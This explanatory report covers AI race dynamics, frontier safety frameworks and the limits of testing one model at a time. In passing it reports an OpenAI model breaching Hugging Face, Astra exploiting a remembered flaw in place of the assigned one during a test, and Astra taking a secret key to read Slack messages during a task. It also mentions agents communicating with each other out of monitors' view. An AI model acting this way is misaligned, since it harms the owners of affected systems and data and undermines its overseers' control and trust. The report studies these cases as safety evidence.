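# Competitive AI deployment by states and companies, and the risks that testing one model at a time misses

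## What is strategic AI deployment, and how are AI models tested for safety today?

Strategic AI deployment means using artificial intelligence (AI) mainly to gain or keep an advantage over a rival state or company. In most safety testing, a developer decides whether the risk of releasing one of its own models is acceptable. But competing states and companies deploy many models at once, and a judgement about one model may not hold for all of them together.

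The US military is a clear example. In a strategy memorandum dated 9 January, the US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, called military AI a race "for the foreseeable future" and concluded that "speed wins". It issued two other AI memoranda the same day, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), an alert to defence contractors from the law firm Holland & Knight. Under the strategy, officials must arrange with AI vendors to deploy the newest models within 30 days of public release, and must make this a primary criterion when they buy. A platform called GenAI.mil is to give three million civilian and military staff access to leading American models. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that does not come from statute, and officials must remove "blockers" in areas that include test and evaluation, contracting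 and hiring. On safety, the memorandum states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the degree to which a model does what its makers and users intend.

This shows that officials ranked two risks in advance, for all models, and gave the rival as their reason. It does not show that the department has fielded a dangerous model. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy* likewise argues that the service must hurry because adversaries "are investing heavily to erode our advantage".

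The company example concerns releasing AI rather than adopting it. In April 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, revised its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is its policy on dangerous capabilities. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company would now consider releasing a model it rated a "critical risk" if a rival laboratory had already released a similar one. A competitor's release would then be a reason for OpenAI to release its own model. OpenAI has also held models back. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, the company gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had withheld because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

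### One model, many systems

A *model* is the trained network, and a *system* is the product or agent that somebody builds around it with tools and rules. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with OpenAI's products. GPT-5 is a model that processes text, images and audio, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

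An imagined model helps illustrate the distinction. Its developer first trains it on a huge collection of text and pictures, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Engineers then refine it, for instance by rewarding the answers they want and penalising the ones they don't. The result is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which does nothing until somebody runs it. The developer then places the model with a cloud company, which runs it and lets customers send it requests over the internet.

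Suppose a bank signs up to use an AI model from a cloud company. Its engineers link the model to account records, write instructions about what it may tell a borrower, add a filter for forbidden replies and route disputed cases to staff. The bank's system is the model together with these additions. A ministry might take the same model from the same company and connect it to its own files, under different rules. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes a real government example, plans to integrate commercial models such as xAI's Grok across the Department of War's classified and unclassified networks.

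The bank and the ministry now run different systems built on the same model. A faulty filter at the bank affects only the bank, but a fault in the model is present in both systems. The staff and rules at one institution may catch that fault while those at the other miss it.

The *ecosystem* is all such systems in use, together with the suppliers and institutions that connect them. In this example, it includes the developer, the cloud company, the bank and the ministry, as well as a rival bank that runs another developer's model and whose system may exchange messages with the first bank's. Hardly anyone can see all of it. Bengio and colleagues note that cloud providers, model developers and hosting platforms can each assess different risks but share limited information, which makes it hard to tell which risks are most likely.

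### How a developer tests a model

A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy for testing its most capable models and deciding which safeguards they need. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023. These frameworks centre on "if-then" commitments, under which the developer adds certain protections if tests find a certain dangerous ability. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), released on 28 May to explain how the company's practices fit Californian and European law, covers this process from testing to safeguards.

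The work starts with a threat model, meaning a plausible route from something the AI model can do to severe harm. In biology, for example, the model might give a person with basic technical training enough help to produce a known biological weapon. OpenAI's staff draw up these scenarios and, where they see fit, consult outside specialists and government agencies. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the scenarios. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

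The company then tests the model's capabilities. Its evaluators can't let a novice build a weapon to test for this danger, so they measure stand-ins for it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes some that developers have used. Biology experts may write long questions and compare the model's answers with those of specialists, or researchers may run "uplift" trials to measure how much access to the model helps novices. Human experts also probe the model directly, which is called red-teaming, and outside evaluators may run slower and more expensive studies. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because better tools and prompting may later reveal more capabilities.

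The evaluators compare the results with a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches the middle of OpenAI's three tiers if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. "Counterfactual" means compared with what they could have done anyway, which OpenAI judges by the tools available in 2021, so a model's score is no lower if a rival's newer chatbot already gives the same help. The top tier covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or one that can carry out the whole process through connected equipment without a human. OpenAI makes an overall judgement rather than relying on test scores alone, and it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers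 took this precaution in 2025.

A model's tier determines its safeguards. Some safeguards restrict use, such as filters on the model's inputs and outputs. Others protect the weights from theft, such as encryption and a rule that several people must approve access. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses two thresholds to set when safeguards must be in place. A model that reaches "High" must have them before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

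OpenAI itself decides whether to release its models, based on residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. If it judges that risk too high, it does not deploy the model until further measures reduce it. If it accepts the risk, staff write a justification that includes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. In its November post, OpenAI describes separate safety reviews when a model moves from research to employee use and from employee use to public use. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

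After release, the company uses automated detectors and human investigators to watch for misuse, and it keeps a plan for responding to incidents. At least every six months, it decides whether to update the published risk report on its most capable models. Monitoring adds to computing costs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the increase at about 20% for OpenAI's newer monitoring. In the July 2026 breach, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

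Outside groups also test models, but their role is limited. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the four assessors that OpenAI admitted in November 2026. Apollo Research is to examine whether models could work covertly against their developers' intentions, METR to study alignment and monitoring on the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, Transluce to look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire to analyse models during training. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told WXPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expected to deepen the arrangement. Even with full access, all four would be examining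 only one company's models. The US government also tests models, up to 30 days before release, but companies take part voluntarily and the standards are secret. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns* that neither side even has to disclose that a test took place.

### How many developers have a framework

In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published a frontier safety policy. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. By then, twenty companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which date from a May 2024 summit in Seoul and include a promise to publish such a policy. Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and Minimax were among the signatories that had not yet published one, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

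All twelve documents include safeguards on deployment, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting development in eight. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the documents against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The highest score was 34%.

The law has begun to rely on these policies. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and, as Stelling and colleagues explain, can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice must supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. As those duties approached, five of the largest developers published or updated fuller versions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The policies also change quickly,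 so any description of a company's commitments needs a date. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to 3.4 before the end of the year, and OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

### How risk grows from one system to many

OpenAI, following European law, uses "systemic" to describe severe harms that one advanced model might help cause. In finance, the word refers to the breakdown of a whole system rather than the failure of one bank. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that a definition based only on the abilities of single models contradicts decades of research, because systemic risk comes from how the parts of a system interact. They sort AI's systemic risks by where they arise: in one model that everybody adopts, in several models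 that fail together, in large online platforms, or in institutions such as the police. Their account also provides a basis for sorting risks by how the harm grows, which is more useful for testing: small harms can add up, failures can coincide, and one failure can set off another.

Job applications show how small harms add up. An applicant who uses an AI assistant to send forty polished letters instead of five does no noticeable damage. When most applicants do it, employers can no longer read all the letters or learn anything from a carefully written one. Testing any one assistant would reveal few problems, because none has malfunctioned.

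Suppose a parent asks three chatbots from three companies whether a child can safely have two medicines on the same day, gets the same answer from each and feels reassured. If all three models learned from the same mistaken web page, the second and third answers are no evidence that the first is right. This is a *correlated failure*, in which errors coincide more often than they would if the models erred independently. Researchers have to measure how often this happens with real models.

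In a *cascade*, an error passes from one system to the next and changes on the way. Suppose a café's AI assistant summarises a supplier's email and gives the delivery date as the 21st instead of the 12th. The stock system uses that summary, finds a nine-day gap and orders milk from another supplier. Both deliveries arrive, and the wrong date has led to spoiled milk and an unpaid bill. The stock system did what its owner wanted with the information it had, so it would have passed a test run on it alone.

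The mechanisms can combine. For example, if hundreds of cafés use the same assistant and it misreads a supplier's email to all of them one morning, their extra orders may use up a wholesaler's stock.

Developers consider some factors beyond the model they are testing. OpenAI, for example, lists market analyses and experience with other deployed models among the inputs to its risk assessments. But the final decision still concerns one model, and each developer accepts some residual risk separately from the rest. An optimist could argue that this is enough, because if no single model can do serious harm, a group of them should not be able to either, and different models might even catch one another's mistakes. The café example is invented, so it cannot refute this argument. Only evidence about real models and the connections between them can show whether every model can pass its own test while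 the population of models remains unsafe.

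## Why would rivals deploy AI before its risks are understood?

Developers decide for themselves how much residual risk to accept, and a rival can change that decision even if the AI system stays the same. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to work out how far this pressure might go. Later writers on AI races often return to that model.

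### A race between two teams

"Racing to the Precipice" describes a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A team with capability 1.2 that takes every precaution scores 0.2 and loses to a team with capability 0.9 that cuts its safety level to 0.6 and scores 0.3. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as planned, so this winner has a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of causing a disaster.

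Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have enmity 1 and capabilities that range up to 1.5, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. If one team then lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.0067, which raises its expected payoff by the same amount. The extra 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway lowers its expected payoff by only 0.005, so the team makes the cut. The other team reasons the same way, and both keep cutting until a win is worth so little that the gain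 no longer exceeds the loss. That happens at a safety level of 0.75, where a win is worth 0.75 and the gain is 0.0067 × 0.75, or about 0.005. This is the Nash equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Both teams are worse off there. Each still wins half the time, since they made equal cuts, but the risk of disaster has risen from zero to 25%, which lowers each team's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.375.

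When teams know nothing about capabilities, the equilibrium safety level is the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a limit of 1. If the maximum capability is 1.5 times enmity, adding a third team lowers the safety level from 0.75 to 0.5, because a team with a one-in-three chance of winning has less to lose by taking risks than a team with a one-in-two chance. Halving enmity in the two-team case raises the safety level to 1, which means full precautions.

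Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for the same enmity and range of capabilities:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about anyone's capability | 25% | 50% |
| Its own capability | 50% | 62.5% |
| Every team's capability | 52% | 63% |

A team that knows it is weak would seldom win by being careful, so it takes more risk. In the two-team case, even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of only 0.75 once it knows its own capability, and all weaker teams choose less. When every team's capability is public, the leader risks being overtaken if it sets its safety level higher than its lead. For example, if it is ahead by 0.3 and sets its safety level above 0.3, the runner-up can overtake it by taking fewer precautions.

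Adding a team can lower the risk if skill varies widely and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to come first among many. The percentages are based on invented values for enmity and capability, so for real developers they are informative only about whether the risk rises or falls.

### When the race is to deploy

A race to deploy AI has no single prize and no obvious end. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which teams compete over many rounds and split a market in proportion to their speed. A team that skips precautions and moves 1.5 times as fast as its careful rival takes 60% of the market. The careful team can survive on the remaining 40%, so there is less pressure on any one decision than in a race where the winner takes everything. But teams face the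 same choice with every update, and the chance of a disaster rises each time the winner skips precautions.

The incentive to deploy early also depends on who bears the harm. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is equally bad for every team, whereas in *To regulate or not* (2019) only the careless team bears the risk. A bank whose chatbot misquotes loan terms is close to the second case, because it pays for its own mistakes and so has a reason to test. An engineered pandemic would hit careful and careless companies alike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason why even such a large shared loss may not make companies wait. If a company would suffer the same catastrophe whether it or its rival went first, the loss doesn't affect its choice, so only the advantage of going first matters.

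That reasoning depends on the rival pressing ahead regardless. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that respond to each other. Each firm can change its speed at any moment, from a full stop to a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Whenever the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader holds back until safety research catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can persist, so the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

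A risk low enough for firms to accept can still be alarmingly high. Suppose that both firms' profits grow by 10% a year if they race and by 5% if they keep pace with safety research. If the risk is constant, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that both firms prefer racing together as long as the chance of disaster is below about 5% a year. At 4% a year, the chance of a disaster within ten years is about one in three. The firms accept this risk because, by assumption, they count only their own lost profits. If they also counted the harm to everyone else, restraint would be easier to sustain.

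The two models differ on whether information about rivals helps. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so they can use what they know about a rival only to decide when to gamble. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond when a rival speeds up, provided they notice in time. Adding a delay between a firm's internal progress and its public deployment made restraint harder to sustain, because a firm could build a bigger lead before its rival saw it. Developers release one AI system after another and watch each other's releases, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model. If that model applies, openness about unreleased systems should make restraint easier to sustain.

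### What companies and states hope to gain

For a company, the most direct gain from deploying early is market share. A bank that has built a system around one model will be reluctant to switch suppliers, so an early customer may be worth more than the first year's fees. Early deployment also provides requests from real users, which show a developer where its model fails and let it correct the problem before a rival with fewer users discovers the same one. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much either motive has shortened any particular safety test.

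States have several goals for AI. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) describes national competition as five races. These are to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work; to adopt AI throughout the economy; to apply it in the military and intelligence services; to dominate the global AI ecosystem; and to avoid a race to the bottom on safety that ends in a large disaster.

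Only the race to AGI looks much like Armstrong and colleagues' contest. A country gains from economic adoption year after year, and a rival's head start doesn't end the competition. A country dominates the global AI ecosystem when other countries' ministries and companies build on its models, chips and cloud services. They then depend on it for updates and find it costly to leave, so its government has a reason to push exports early even when no military threat is close.

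The American military documents its own motives fairly well. Besides setting deadlines and allowing waivers in its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War set up seven "pace-setting projects", each with a first demonstration due within six months. One is to develop AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Another is GenAI.mil, which the department launched in December 2025, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

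The strategy also makes units inside the department compete. Officials are to rank a wider group of AI projects by speed and impact, and to base future funding mainly on measures of usage and effect on missions. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. Programme managers therefore have a reason to deploy quickly regardless of what foreign adversaries do. The strategy's approach to data from use is also much like a company's. It describes two decades of operational data as an American advantage, and calls for feedback from operators "within days not years".

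Competition between states can affect companies through such purchases. The department wants models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications, and told its buyers to add "any lawful use" wording to AI contracts within 180 days. A developer that insists on tighter limits risks losing a very large customer to a competitor that doesn't.

The unclassified strategy names no adversary and doesn't estimate how fast any other country is moving. It is therefore good evidence of what American officials believe about the race, but it doesn't show whether China, the rival they worry about most often, is deploying AI at a similar pace. The belief alone is enough to affect decisions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival. Racing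 would also make the United States and China more secretive and less able to cooperate on safety research. According to Fudenberg and Koh, that secrecy would make it harder for either side to slow down.

### Promises that depend on competitors

If these pressures are real, they should affect what developers promise. The clearest case is Anthropic, the developer of Claude. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's safety policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. One executive, quoted by Semafor, explained that it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

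The new policy separates the protections Anthropic plans to adopt whatever others do from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. The two differ most for models that could automate AI research. For these, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong case that even top-tier states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Under its own plan, Anthropic promises ambitious research projects on security, closer monitoring of its internal AI development and published reports. It announced in April that it had launched the security projects.

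An appendix sets out three situations in which competitors' behaviour determines what Anthropic must do. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match them, delaying if necessary. If one competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay. "Highly capable" covers only models past the threshold for automating AI research.

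None of these covers a careless competitor close behind, which is the situation that matters most in a race. The current version, 3.4 of July 2026, partly fills the gap by adding that Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing even in cases outside the appendix. The company can still choose to pause, but outsiders can no longer hold it to a promise to do so.

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this argument, because in the model only the winner's safety level affects the risk, so a careful developer that loses the race does nothing to reduce it. The argument is weaker for deployed systems. Many are in use at once and each can add to the danger, so a developer that holds one back may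 reduce the total risk even if its rivals carry on. Anthropic also wrote in February that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so the change is evidence of what the company expects competition to do.

In April 2025, OpenAI announced a clause in its Preparedness Framework under which it might "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "more protective". These conditions are stricter than press accounts suggested, but they could still allow safeguards to weaken gradually. One developer might relax its requirements a little, and a second might then do the same because it judges that its own release adds only slightly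 to the danger. OpenAI has since begun to rewrite the framework, so the clause may not survive in this form.

### The restraint of 2026

OpenAI did not always put speed first in 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company announced on 18 August that it had changed several safety practices, and it disclosed a two-week pause in the training used to prepare its latest models for deployment. Later that year it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

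The August pause lasted two weeks, so it would matter only if a rival was close enough to take advantage of it. Heavier monitoring may well cost more than the pause over time, because the extra computing that Constantin reported continues for as long as the monitoring does. Withholding a finished model also means giving up sales. But judging by its number, GPT-6.1 is an update, and a company loses less if it can keep selling the previous version.

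Incidents clearly contributed to the August changes. Axios reported that the changes followed the breach of Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model and the company's conclusion that another unreleased model, Astra, might have reached a critical threshold for cyberattack capabilities. The breach was an accident that forced a response, whereas the Astra finding is the kind that a safety framework is meant to make a developer act on before any harm occurs. The two came within weeks of each other, so outsiders can't easily tell which would have been enough by itself. The GPT-6.1 decision is better evidence of voluntary restraint because OpenAI cited its own safety standards, though the company made that decision in the aftermath of a very public failure.

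In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to "pace the frontier" by slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies.

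This support is weaker evidence against the race than it looks. In the two-team case, each team expects a payoff of 0.5 if both take full precautions and 0.375 if both race, so a team that is already racing should be happy to sign a letter asking everybody to stop, but it won't stop first. Better evidence would be a developer that slowed down alone, at a real loss to itself, while a close rival carried on and no recent accident had forced it to slow down. The August pause doesn't meet these conditions, and GPT-6.1 meets them only in part.

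Still, the calls may change expectations, which matter in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range of risk. Agreements could also change expectations, including the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 and the talks between the United States and China. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies a race model to the White House accord and divides the pressure to race into impatience, the risk each developer imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. An agreement that makes developers bear more of the risk they impose on others would not change the contest for the prize, so some of the pressure would remain.

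### Does haste make a military stronger?

Supporters of rapid military adoption think delay is dangerous. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, has emphasised that the department historically deployed too little AI, according to Annett and Giordano. While staff wait for a new model, they keep working with slower tools and making human mistakes, and an opponent who deploys earlier starts learning from the technology sooner. Laboratory tests can't reproduce everything that happens in the field, so some faults will appear only in use. On this reasoning, a military that insists on certainty before deploying anything may end up with worse equipment and no better knowledge of its risks.

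Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that lower standards would weaken the military they are meant to help. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They start with the Cold War, when engineers developed formal risk analysis for nuclear technology during an arms race with the Soviet Union. One of these engineers, Chauncey Starr, had worked on the atomic bomb but still proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people, because that was roughly the risk people already accepted in everyday life. Starr thought that technical experts should estimate a risk and society should decide whether to accept it.

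Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers and AI safety organisations have taken over that second job. These groups invoke a race with China to justify accepting more risk, and they use established terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" more loosely than safety engineers do. A military that relies on their assurances may deploy systems with weaknesses an adversary can exploit. Unreliable systems could also lead commanders into tactical mistakes. The United States would then lose some of the advantage it had rushed to protect.

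Their argument is historical and conceptual, and it doesn't measure the failure rate of any military AI system. They wrote before the Department of War told officials to remove "blockers" in test and evaluation, but the instruction is close to what they warned about. The department's 30-day deadline for new models adds a further difficulty, because once a model is public, an adversary's engineers can start looking for its weaknesses on the same day as the department's own testers.

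The two sides also judge safety by different standards. Supporters of speed can point out that the people AI would assist or replace make errors too, so a system only needs to do better than they do. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as the standard for defence systems, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Either side can be right, depending on the use. If a model drafts routine letters, comparing it with the average clerk seems fair, and a six-month delay for testing would do more harm than good. If a model helps to select targets, an unfamiliar kind of error could kill people before anyone recognised it. The weak point in the department's strategy is that it treats slowness as worse than imperfect alignment in both cases.

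Jackson argues that a country doesn't have to choose between managing risk and competing, because what counts in the long run is the net benefit of AI after subtracting losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose one country adopts AI two years before another. Each gets benefits worth 100 a year, but the early country loses 60 a year to incidents, while the later one, which prepared better, loses 30. The early country is 80 ahead when the later one starts. After that, the later country gains 70 a year to the other's 40, so it catches up in less than three years.

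Jackson's scenarios are also hypothetical, and they leave out a possibility that worries advocates of speed. The first country to build a very advanced AI might use it to stop others from catching up, in which case the later country would never get its three years. His argument is stronger for ordinary adoption, where benefits arrive gradually and many users are poorly prepared. He cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which only one in five said they had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. But a country's losses from AI incidents also depend on how other countries and companies use AI, and even the best-prepared country cannot test every foreign system that might harm it.

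## What does testing one model at a time leave out?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Four weeks earlier, it had warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the top danger level for cyberattacks. By the day of release, it had concluded that Astra had reached that level, and it launched the model with extra safeguards. OpenAI published its tests and reasoning, so the release shows fairly clearly what a decision about one model covers.

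### How OpenAI decided to release GPT-6 Astra

The main record is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card reports a developer's tests of a new model and the safeguards on it. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, "High" for biological and chemical weapons, and below "High" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research.

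A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI began with automated tests, including ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, and scores how far it gets towards running its own code. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated. In one task, Astra had failed to exploit the flaw it was given and had successfully used a different one it remembered. Staff therefore built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unreported flaws during the test.

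OpenAI's security experts then gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, along with standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. The experts watched for safety and checked results but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Its attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. In tests by Irregular, an outside security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for Sol, but never succeeded against a fully hardened target.

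In biology, Astra exceeded OpenAI's warning level on three of the four tests of its ability to help novices, and on none of the four tests for the Critical tier. It scored 56% on one set of virology questions, above the warning level of 31%, which was set near the 80th percentile of human experts.

The testers used different conditions for different questions. They measured Astra's capabilities with its usual filters switched off, and for some biology tests they used a version trained not to refuse. Four outside companies tested the safeguards by attacking the model while they were on, and none found a bypass that met OpenAI's severity criteria. Staff studied how Astra behaves at work by placing it in simulated offices with email, messaging and sales software. They also replayed 54,218 tasks that employees had given to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while another AI model simulated the tools'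 responses.

On the recommendation of its Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's leadership then determined that the safeguards were "sufficient for Astra's public launch". These included trained refusals, filters that block dangerous answers, and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and can stop it mid-task. As a further safeguard, only a group of testers would at first be able to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

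The decision was therefore about whether one model, behind one company's safeguards, was fit to launch. Within that limit, OpenAI considered a fairly wide range of scenarios, including a user who combines harmless-looking steps across several sessions, accounts and products. But OpenAI can follow such a user only through its own records. If the user takes half the work to a rival's model, each company may see only ordinary requests.

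OpenAI also acknowledges that none of its measurements of contact between agents covers agents working for the same user in the same Codex setup, although staff had noticed such agents communicating in internal tests. After the launch, on 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Customers can also build their own agents, so the September decision had to cover many products that did not yet exist.

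### Small risks add up

Suppose that 20 organisations each deploy an AI system, and that each system has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a year. Every operator considers 1% acceptable. If the systems fail independently, the chance that all 20 get through the year without an accident is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 82%. The chance of at least one accident is the remainder:

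1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

Over five years at the same rate, it rises to about 63%. The result depends heavily on how many systems there are and how safe each one is:

| Number of independent deployments | Chance of at least one accident in a year, at 1% each | At 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

These rates are invented, but they show that limiting the risk of each deployment doesn't limit the total risk unless someone also limits the number of deployments. To keep the risk for the group of 20 at 1% a year, each operator would have to cut its own risk to about 0.05%, which is 20 times stricter than the standard it chose for itself.

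It also matters whether the systems fail independently. If one hidden flaw made all 20 fail together, the chance of any accident in a given year would be only 1%, but all 20 accidents would happen at once. The average would still be 0.2 accidents a year, but a hospital or fire service would find 20 simultaneous accidents much harder to cope with than the same number spread over time.

The Astra tests allow a similar calculation with measured rates. When OpenAI replayed the Codex tasks, its monitor flagged 34 of the 54,218 runs for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. In one case, somebody had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The rate is 0.063%, less than half of Sol's 0.135%. OpenAI describes it as very low, but a million similar tasks would produce about 630 flags.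 If Astra's improvement led people to give it more than about 2.1 times as many tasks as Sol, the number of flags would rise even though Astra is safer per task.

Many flagged actions may do no harm. OpenAI also cautions that the replay is better evidence about use inside the company than about use by the public, who give the model different work. So the calculation is useful mainly because it separates the rate of failure per task from the number of tasks. The failure rate is a property of the model under given conditions. A test before release can't measure the number of tasks, which depends on sales, prices and the choices of millions of users.

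Some harms are too slight to flag in any single conversation. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, gives an example (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Researchers found that posts on a ChatGPT forum about attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply almost six months before the mainstream press reported the problem. A tester who read one affectionate exchange might well have passed it, since the change became visible only when somebody counted across many users.

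Adding up the risks from AI leaves out the accidents it prevents. If the 20 organisations had previously used manual procedures with a 2% yearly risk each, their combined chance of an accident in a given year was about 33%, and AI has cut it to 18%. Accumulated risk is therefore not an argument against deployment in general. But someone has to calculate the combined risk to tell whether it rose or fell, and 20 separate approvals don't include that calculation.

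### A baseline that moves

Developers sometimes judge a release by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. This is reasonable. Without some comparison of this kind, a strict reviewer would have to treat even a chemistry textbook as dangerous. If three available models already explain how to attack a certain kind of server, withholding a fourth protects hardly anyone and denies its customers whatever benefits it would have brought. A developer also can't control what its rivals have released.

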